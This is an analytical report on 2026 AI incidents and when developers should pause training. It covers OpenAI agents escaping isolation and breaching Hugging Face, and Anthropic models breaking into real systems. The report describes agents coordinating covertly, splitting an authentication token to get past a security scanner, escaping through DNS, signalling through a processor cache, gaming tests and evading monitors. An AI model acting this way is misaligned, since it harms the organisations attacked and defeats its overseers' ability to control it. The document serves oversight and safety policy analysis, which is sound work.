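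Tests of what a model can do can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. A model that recognises a test can hide an ability, so the test misses it, and models also exploit loopholes in tests more often than before. A model that exploits a loophole might score highly without having the skill being tested. The score would then be a false alarm, but the cheating could itself be a warning sign. Such cheating happened in ExploitGym, where OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit a flaw themselves, and agents looked for the solutions instead.

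Even an honest result can be hard to turn into a probability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Someone could have written that sentence whether they thought the chance was 5% or 60%. It may be all the evidence supports, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is above a given bar.

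Developers can measure some of these quantities better. They can plant dangerous behaviour in a small number of runs and count how many the monitor catches, although the planted behaviour will resemble dangers they already know about. They can examine a random sample of runs that raised no alert, which is the only direct way to look for misses. But if one run in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one. They can also record how every alert turned out. These measurements would be better than a guess, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they fall well short of an insurer's record of car accidents.

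Losses are even harder to estimate. A few days of lost training have a rough price, but the harm a halt prevents could be anything from a spoiled test result to an attack on a company unconnected to the test. The developer needs only the ratio between the two, however, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. If the developer thinks the chance of real danger is between 1% and 50%, it should halt whenever the averted loss is more than 100 times the cost of halting, and carry on whenever it is less than twice that cost. The exact probability matters only when the ratio is between 2 and 100.

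In the case of the missing file, an escape would be thousands of times worse than freezing the one agent, so the developer can freeze it without working out how likely an escape is. Cancelling the release would be a much greater loss, and whether to do it may depend on that probability. The developer should therefore spend the week finding out where the file came from.

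## Whether an earlier halt would have prevented harm: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

On 12 May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on an internal server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Between the two events, OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times. The company continued the work after the first two and halted some of it for about two days after the third.

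Almost everything the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself, in its incident report and a summary published the same day in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Late May: agents exchange messages

Other agents found notes like the one from 12 May and began leaving their own, until the server meant to supply them with software had become a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI hasn't said what the team did about this.

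The team therefore knew that agents were communicating and going online when they were not supposed to. It probably didn't know that some had already taken an interest in Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts on Hugging Face and were sending oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. This looked like a search for a way in, though there is no evidence that the agents found one. He thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July breach by catching this behaviour in May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the events of 13 May and had told Hugging Face privately about the activity he found.

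A halt in May would have interrupted the training of research models that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI would have lost some training time, but no customer was waiting for the result. Staff also had much less disruptive options, such as closing the message board and telling the people responsible for security.

The model that led the July attack was trained while the message board and the internet access were available, so a halt in May might have prevented more than any later one. It could have changed what the model learned, while a halt in July could only have interrupted particular agents. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to this model, and that the training had rewarded such behaviour.

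An earlier halt might not have prevented the harm, however. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which it deliberately let agents work together, and it found agents improvising other ways to communicate. If staff had closed one message board and resumed the same training, the agents could have made another.

### 27 June: an alert from a hacking test

By late June some of the agents were taking the hacking test ExploitGym. On 26 June they gained administrator control of the server. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

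This was understandable, because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, and staff had found where the alert came from. But the test explained only why agents were attacking software, not why they were moving through OpenAI's own network or why agents that were meant to work alone were helping one another. Finding the alert's source also didn't show that it was a false alarm. Staff may not have known that the agents had administrator control, since OpenAI mentions finding evidence of it only on 5 July.

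Stopping the test would have been one of the least disruptive halts in the sequence. OpenAI would have lost the computing time already spent on it, and some results would have been delayed, but it could have recovered these losses by running the test again.

A halt on 27 June would probably have spared OpenAI the outage of 4 July and ended the agents' control of the server a week earlier. By itself, it would not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs that began on or after 7 July and escaped through a different flaw. The halt would have helped prevent the breach only if staff had used it to ask why agents kept getting round their restrictions. They could plausibly have done so, since somebody would have had to decide when to restart the test and might have asked what the earlier team had seen.

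### 5 to 7 July: a halt and a restart

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, along with other changes that showed how deeply the agents had compromised the server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' login credentials, closed the flaw they had used and built a new copy. It also paused some evaluations, which it approved restarting on 7 July.

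OpenAI halted some of its tests several days before any harm to Hugging Face in July, but this didn't prevent the breach. People who favour early halting need to account for that. Staff had repaired the server, but the models were as inclined as before to look for a way round it. The earliest runs covered by METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet again about three hours later, just after midnight, and had a new message board by the end of the next day.

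One team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages in May, the responders of 27 June had seen it again, and now there was clear evidence that agents had taken over a server. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know that the message board existed or realise how much the communication mattered. They were therefore deciding whether a faulty server was safe to use again, rather than whether to restart models that had repeatedly worked together to get round their restrictions.

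A longer halt would have delayed the hacking tests. That would have been a loss, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The research model that led the attack had no release to delay, so OpenAI could have kept it out of the tests while investigating.

OpenAI could also have restarted on a smaller scale. METR reports that researchers launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, many of which ran for days. Only about 1,200 of them used the main message board, so a trial with a few dozen agents could easily have missed the problem. A trial with several hundred agents, watched closely for a day, might well have revealed it, given how quickly agents got back online.

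The restart is the hardest of the three decisions to defend. The evidence was strongest then, the work had already stopped, and waiting a few more days would have done little harm. The leaders lacked information that others in the company had. That makes their mistake easier to understand, but it also suggests that a longer halt would have been useless unless somebody had collected that information.

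### 8 to 20 July: the breach and its discovery

For the next eleven days, staff didn't know what was happening, so they made no decision about stopping the agents. On 9 July the agents broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said its own platform was unaffected. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained login details for several of its internal systems and copied four private collections of code.

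METR found that about 700 agents took part. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI stopped the agents because of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company didn't learn of the breach until a week later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

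OpenAI discovered its part in the breach only because agents also attacked its systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, early Sunday morning in San Francisco, a security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents reached 956 stored secrets that day, including login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

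According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read those secrets at 14:43. A halt within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have protected the secrets, so the harm from delay is fairly clear in this instance. But the responders did not know at first which job was responsible. Stopping it immediately would have meant stopping many other jobs too, which would have been much more disruptive than stopping a single test.

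On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI blocked the test that day but took longer to shut down the model most responsible. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

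### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its claim that its current monitoring would have flagged the agents' activity more than a day before the breach. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the same incident used to improve it, and the system may do less well on a new one.

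To prevent harm, an alert also has to lead to a halt. On 27 June staff received an alert and investigated it, correctly up to a point, but let the test continue. A second alert on 9 or 10 July could also have failed to stop the test without something like OpenAI's later 30-minute rule. A warning a day before the Hugging Face breach might still have come too late to protect Modal's customer.

The claim does support a different criticism of OpenAI. Before July, the company was monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' coding work with agents. It had not applied these monitors to the hacking tests, where it had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI might have prevented the breach by extending its monitoring, which would have been less disruptive than halting anything. People who would let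 a system run until there is stronger evidence assume that somebody is collecting that evidence, but nobody was doing so in these tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report that two employees had raised concerns about the monitoring of tests months earlier.

### Hindsight

OpenAI wrote in its incident report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a phrase Metz and Stone quote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have", which admits a mistake and not just that an earlier response was possible.

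One argument for the weaker wording is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The company runs many tests in which agents are supposed to attack software. If its on-call staff had already investigated a hundred alerts like the one of 27 June and found nothing dangerous, letting the test continue would have been an ordinary decision. Anyone who knows about the breach can pick out the three signs that led up to it and ignore the ones that led nowhere. OpenAI also describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so it had no precedent to learn from.

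The reply is that the signs came from several sources and grew more serious. In May, a team saw that the agents had broken rules about communication and internet access. By late June the agents were moving through the company's network, which a security tool flagged, and by early July they had taken over a server, which an outage exposed. The innocent explanation for the June alert also doesn't fit the events in May, when agents were exchanging messages during ordinary training tasks unrelated to hacking.

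Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different people. The on-call staff saw one alert, perhaps after a long history of harmless ones. They may also have become used to agents breaking small rules, which sociologists call normalisation of deviance. The hindsight argument is a fair defence of the staff, but a much weaker defence of the company, which had all three signs while lacking a reliable way to bring them to the same person.

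The decision of 27 June may have been close under the formula for halting. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 200 such alerts signalled real danger, and that stopping the test gave staff a one in ten chance of finding and fixing the underlying problem. A halt would then prevent a breach once in 2,000 times, so it would be worthwhile only if a breach were more than 2,000 times as harmful as interrupting one test. That is possible, since the breach harmed another company and led OpenAI to shut down a family of models and pause training, but it isn't obvious. If one alert in ten was real, the breach would need to be only 100 times as harmful, and the case for stopping would be strong. OpenAI could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its past alerts turned out.

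By 5 July there was much less uncertainty, because the responders had found an unauthorised administrator account. They no longer had to judge the danger by how often alerts turn out to be real.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and on 29 July it announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice to study more data after they pointed out gaps.

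They had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and to more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, a benefit METR valued at about $400,000.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

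These limits matter a great deal when judging whether OpenAI should have halted earlier. What the team saw in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July both fell outside the review period. The agreed questions did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, or whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern of such behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's incident report before publication and did not check its claims. Outsiders have therefore examined in some detail what the agents did after the restart, but they still mostly haven't checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July.

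The investigators also could not run the model most responsible, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The records were too long for the three of them to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. It could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had misled it.

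OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings. An investigator whose access depends on a company's goodwill may find it hard to criticize the company harshly, even if it tries to be fair. Still, without METR and Redwood, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of the attack.

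### OpenAI's changes to incident response

In August OpenAI set out changes to how it handles such incidents, several of which match particular failures in the sequence.

OpenAI plans to sort worrying behaviour into severity levels, each with a required response. The behaviours will include attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, which staff saw in both May and June. With these levels in place, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had a prescribed response to follow instead of having to judge the case from scratch. For RL training, OpenAI is setting thresholds that determine whether it must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run. Such a threshold could have applied in May, while the model was still learning.

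OpenAI also intends to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify people outside the company and approve a restart. Employee reports will go through the same process as monitor alerts. This should make it less likely that one team sees something important and leaders never hear of it.

The company is also building tools that can find and stop evaluations across all its systems by job type, agent type or task. On 19 July, such tools might have let responders stop every hacking test within minutes, before they knew which one was responsible. The tools should also make it easier to find every running copy of a model.

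These are sensible changes, but in August OpenAI was still developing many of them. A severity scale also works best for behaviour that people have already thought of, and OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not look like this one. A list written in April might well have left out agents leaving notes for each other on a server. The scale will need a rule for behaviour that fits no category, and the safest rule would be to treat such behaviour as serious until somebody has explained it.

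The plan for restarts is also incomplete. OpenAI has said that it will name the people who can approve one, but not what they must find out first. On 7 July the company had people with the authority to approve a restart, but they did not know about the message board. OpenAI could address this by requiring staff to search for earlier signs involving the same models before anyone restarts a halted test, which would take perhaps a day or two.

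## What the pauses of 2026 cost and what they achieved

The two-day halt in early July shows little about pausing in general, because OpenAI restarted its tests before anyone had worked out what was wrong. OpenAI reported three other pauses in 2026, and Anthropic reported one. Those four pauses give a better idea of what a developer loses by stopping and what it can do with the time, although nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies themselves.

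| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | The model got past its sandbox and a security scanner | Employees' use of that model | OpenAI reported no wider halt | Not published | New monitoring, tested on replayed incidents |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating | RL training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
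| OpenAI, after 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents on copies of its systems, to find flaws | 11 days | Repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests | Higher-risk RL tasks and some security tests | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks | A monitor that blocks escapes as they happen; manual review of some tasks |

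### The long-running model

The model that got out of a sandbox to post on GitHub had also tried to copy other systems' answers. It noticed that they had submitted successful solutions privately, and it searched for these on the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's command contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the command ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

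After incidents like this, OpenAI stopped its employees from using the model. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built the monitor that can pause a session. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before and missed only low-severity cases.

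Some of those misses are less reassuring than the label suggests. In one, the model found that a resource had disappeared and, for no good reason, logged in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Both events had minor effects, partly through luck. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also began by entering systems they had no reason to be in.

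The replay was a sensible but weak test. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the test could not show how well they would work against a new kind of misbehaviour. The model also didn't always repeat what it had done the first time. And a small set of incidents can't establish that a monitor is very reliable. For instance, a monitor that misses 14% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, OpenAI would need about 300 incidents without a miss.

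OpenAI restored access gradually, and as of 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is better evidence than the replay because it comes from new work, but it depends on the monitor detecting problems when they occur.

### Astra and the August pause

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause it announced on 18 August. The first was the Hugging Face breach. The second was that Astra, which had no part in the breach, had done so well in tests of hacking ability that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher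 than High.

On 7 August OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. In this part of the pause, OpenAI was therefore keeping a commitment it had made before it knew which model would be affected.

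The wider pause in RL training, by contrast, seems to have been OpenAI's own decision. Smaller runs continued, partly so that staff could study how the models behaved before the largest run began. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting. It started the largest run on 28 August, confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September.

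The rating changed how OpenAI trained and used Astra more than it delayed the model. OpenAI moved Astra's training to the most isolated systems and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework during the same weeks. It had good reason to, since the framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, and the breach involved things models had done without being asked. But a company that rewrites its rules during a pause may be tempted to write rules it can already meet.

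### The escape of 20 September

Less than four weeks after the largest run started, another agent got out of its training environment. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to reach ordinary search engines and failed. It then found a mistake in the set-up of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into a numerical address. The environment was passing DNS queries to the outside world, and the agent used them to send questions to a public chatbot.

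Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's own report. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a person had begun reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived.

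That is well over the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allows, but the rule covers only the highest-priority alerts. If this alert was one of them, staff seem to have missed the deadline by about two hours. If it wasn't, the system did not classify an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment as a likely breach of a critical boundary, which would be a fault in how it ranks alerts.

The agent's questions seem to have done no harm. OpenAI still stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, and decided never to resume training the model involved.

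Press accounts differ on why OpenAI paused. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to the escape. The Insider links it to a growing number of reports of out-of-control agents, and mentions agents that had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), says the company paused after the escape. Both could have played a part. The cause matters because an escape from training calls for repairs to the training environment, while misconduct on real websites also calls for changes to the models.

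### Anthropic's pause

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner ran the tests, and somebody had left internet access open by mistake. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

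Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused the RL environments (the simulated settings and tasks in which a model trains) that it considered riskiest. It used the time to build a classifier that recognises when a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. In tests, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic altered the version used in training so that models would not learn to evade it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an improved classifier.

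This restart was more selective than OpenAI's return to work on 7 July, because Anthropic kept some environments closed while reopening others. Anthropic may still have acted late. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that the earliest incident happened in April and that nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic started checking its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

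Anthropic had already intervened in training twice earlier in the year in response to warning signs. In February, it saw that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also piling on disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. Neither habit was dangerous, but both suggested that the model was learning to tailor its output to whatever was scoring it. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the habits appeared, and changed the environments. The loss was about as small as a rollback allows, and only because staff acted early.

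In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that didn't work or that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved nearly as badly. An ordinary training run would contain a much smaller share of flawed environments, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It still suggests that a developer can gain more by fixing a model's training environments than by fixing its containment.

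The spring clean-up did not prevent the break-ins, and Anthropic suspects that remaining faults partly caused them. In some cases its monitors had correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer had dismissed the flag as a false alarm. The company also admits it paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

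### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has given no figures. The lengths of the pauses are a poor substitute for them. Staff who can't train a model may do other useful work, such as security repairs they would have had to make anyway. But a two-week pause can delay a project by more than two weeks if other work depends on its results.

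The loss from monitoring is more definite. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power models use to produce their output. If a developer had a fixed amount of computing power for its models and their monitors, it would get about 17% less work from its models than before, because only 100 of every 120 units would go to the models. Over a year, that is like losing 61 days. The August and September pauses together lasted 25 days, so by this rough measure, permanent monitoring reduces a developer's output more than two such pauses a year would.

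The comparison somewhat overstates how much computing power monitoring uses, because the 20% doesn't apply to other parts of training, such as adjusting the model. The overhead also varies widely between jobs. Still, the comparison shows that people who would keep a system running until they have stronger evidence for halting it must spend extra computing power on monitoring, even in months when nothing goes wrong.

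Cutting models off from the internet has drawbacks too. OpenAI had to build what it calls an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages on which agents can practise browsing. It still keeps some connections for running and monitoring its experiments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that complete separation would require a company to station research teams at data centres around the world. He doubts that the extra security would be worth it.

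The pauses also affected people outside the companies. While Anthropic's pause lasted, outside organisations could not run security tests on its unreleased models. They regained access on condition that they took on more work. Before every evaluation, they now have to check that the sandbox is sealed and have the model try to break out of it under close supervision. They also have to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that can't complete a task often look for another way, and watch every run as it happens. These precautions are reasonable, but a small research group may not have the resources for them. If outside testers drop out as a result, the developer loses a source of warnings.

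Neither company has published how much money or computing power its pauses wasted, how long they delayed any model, or how many outside projects they held up. Neither has estimated what its users lost by waiting. Release delays would also be hard to attribute to the pauses. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because it had lost two weeks of training. The losses from halting, which the formula for when to halt depends on, are therefore still mostly unknown outside the companies, and perhaps inside them too.

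### What the pauses found

OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own defences, an exercise known as red-teaming. It gave teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, the code and configuration of its research systems and told them to break out of isolated copies of those systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the results.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI removed most of the connections through which a model might reach the internet and kept a few for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that agents discovered vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". Agents also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. Some agents that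 were supposed to be isolated found they could communicate through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent changed the cache's contents, and another read the message by timing how long data took to load.

One flaw, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, affected many other organisations and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem.

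OpenAI patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and reported the other flaws to the companies and developers responsible. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out that a persistent agent could have found a route that was harder to exploit.

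These are substantial findings for 11 days' work. But since the agents attacked copies, OpenAI could have looked for the same flaws while training continued. The pause ensured that no model in training could use a flaw before staff had repaired it, and it presumably also freed staff and computing power for the search. A developer that red-teams all the time, as OpenAI now says it does, should need fewer pauses to find such problems, though it may still need them to make repairs.

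The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These cases often appear alongside the September findings, but OpenAI identified them in a longer review of its models' past activity that began after the July breach. They show that the problem was much wider than one attack on one company, and the organisations could at least check their systems.

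### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders also found flaws, though in OpenAI's monitoring and not in its sandboxes. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested the monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off.

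METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent activity of OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. METR also found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents, and a method an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its recent actions from the monitors. Another flaw might have let OpenAI's coding agents do anything the employee running them was allowed to do.

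These findings concern the system on or before 21 July, when OpenAI had already restored access to its long-running model. They don't show that any agent used the flaws. But when OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since the restart, it could see less of what its agents were doing than readers would have assumed.

OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified those patches. Their exercise also ended before the September pause, so it did not test the repairs OpenAI made then. Anyone can examine the Brotli fix, however, because the new version is public.

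The public has seen only a summary of the 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that, unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

### Whether the pauses were long enough

The September escape is the best evidence that OpenAI ended its August pause too soon. In August the company said its new network controls were meant to ensure that breaking into one job or service would not be enough to reach the internet, but on 20 September a single mistake in the DNS set-up allowed the escape. The red-teaming then found weaknesses in nearly all the remaining connections, and many of these weaknesses were presumably there when the largest run started on 28 August.

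However, a longer pause would not have helped by itself. If OpenAI had waited until the end of September without more testing, the DNS mistake would probably still have been there when training resumed. OpenAI had red-teamed its research environments during the August pause, but those tests missed weaknesses that the September tests found in less time. The length of a pause seems to matter less than the tests a system must pass before the developer restarts it.

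The earlier pauses were also useful. In July, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for more than 11 days before the company realised, while in September its monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes. Stopping the run took longer. A delay of two and a half hours would have been short enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before it. The same delay would barely have been short enough on 19 July, when agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert.

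### Restarting without a published standard

One critic objected to how OpenAI had brought back its long-running model. The company replayed some incidents, judged the remaining failures to be minor and restored access, but it had never published how well the safeguards had to perform. Catching "considerably more" of the misbehaviour could mean catching 60% of it or 99%. The critic made a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to hold back a Critical model's development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not published that standard, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met it. Safety frameworks generally cover the triggers for a pause in much more detail than the conditions for ending one.

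OpenAI could have set a pass mark for its monitor after it found the problem and before it ran the replay. For example, it could have required the monitor to catch 95% of the replayed misbehaviour and every attempt to enter another employee's machine. A company that sees the results first can too easily decide that they are good enough. OpenAI could reply that nobody can write a precise standard for a failure that nobody has foreseen, but this applies only to the period before it found the problem. It could hardly have set a pass mark then, because its existing tests had not captured the long-running model's persistence.

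Anthropic came closer to this in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before its members could return to their usual jobs. The criteria applied to staff, not models, and Anthropic has not published them in detail, but it set them before it knew how long the work would take.

OpenAI proposed a more general remedy, safety cases for frontier RL runs, on 28 September, three days before it resumed training. If OpenAI had required one for the run of 28 August, someone would have had to state in writing that agents could not reach the internet from the training environment, and give evidence. The claim would probably have been false, because OpenAI's red-teaming in August had missed weaknesses that were found a month later. A reviewer who asked how hard the testers had tried might have had them test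 again, but one who accepted the August tests as proof would have approved the run anyway.

The proposal is therefore only as good as the testing behind it. OpenAI said in its October statement that intensive red-teaming is now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. By 18 November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases.

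The next such decision will be when to let models in training use the internet again. OpenAI has said it will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company did not say what those safeguards would be.

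## Whether pressure to release distorts the decision

OpenAI will probably have to decide whether its safeguards justify restoring its models' internet access while researchers wait for the connection and rivals release new models. Critics of AI companies believe that this kind of pressure leads developers to explain warnings away. Delay has real downsides that belong in the decision, so wanting to release a model isn't in itself a distortion. The judgement goes wrong if pressure makes staff think a danger is less likely than the evidence suggests, or if the company counts its own losses but not other people's.

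Under the formula for halting, the decision can depend on whose losses a company counts. Suppose that delaying a release would cost a company 10 and avert a harm of 200, of which 50 would fall on the company and 150 on outsiders. If the company counts everyone's losses, it should delay when the chance of real danger is above 5%. If it counts only its own, the threshold rises to 20%, so it would go ahead with the release even if it honestly put the chance of danger at 10%.

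### How pressure could work

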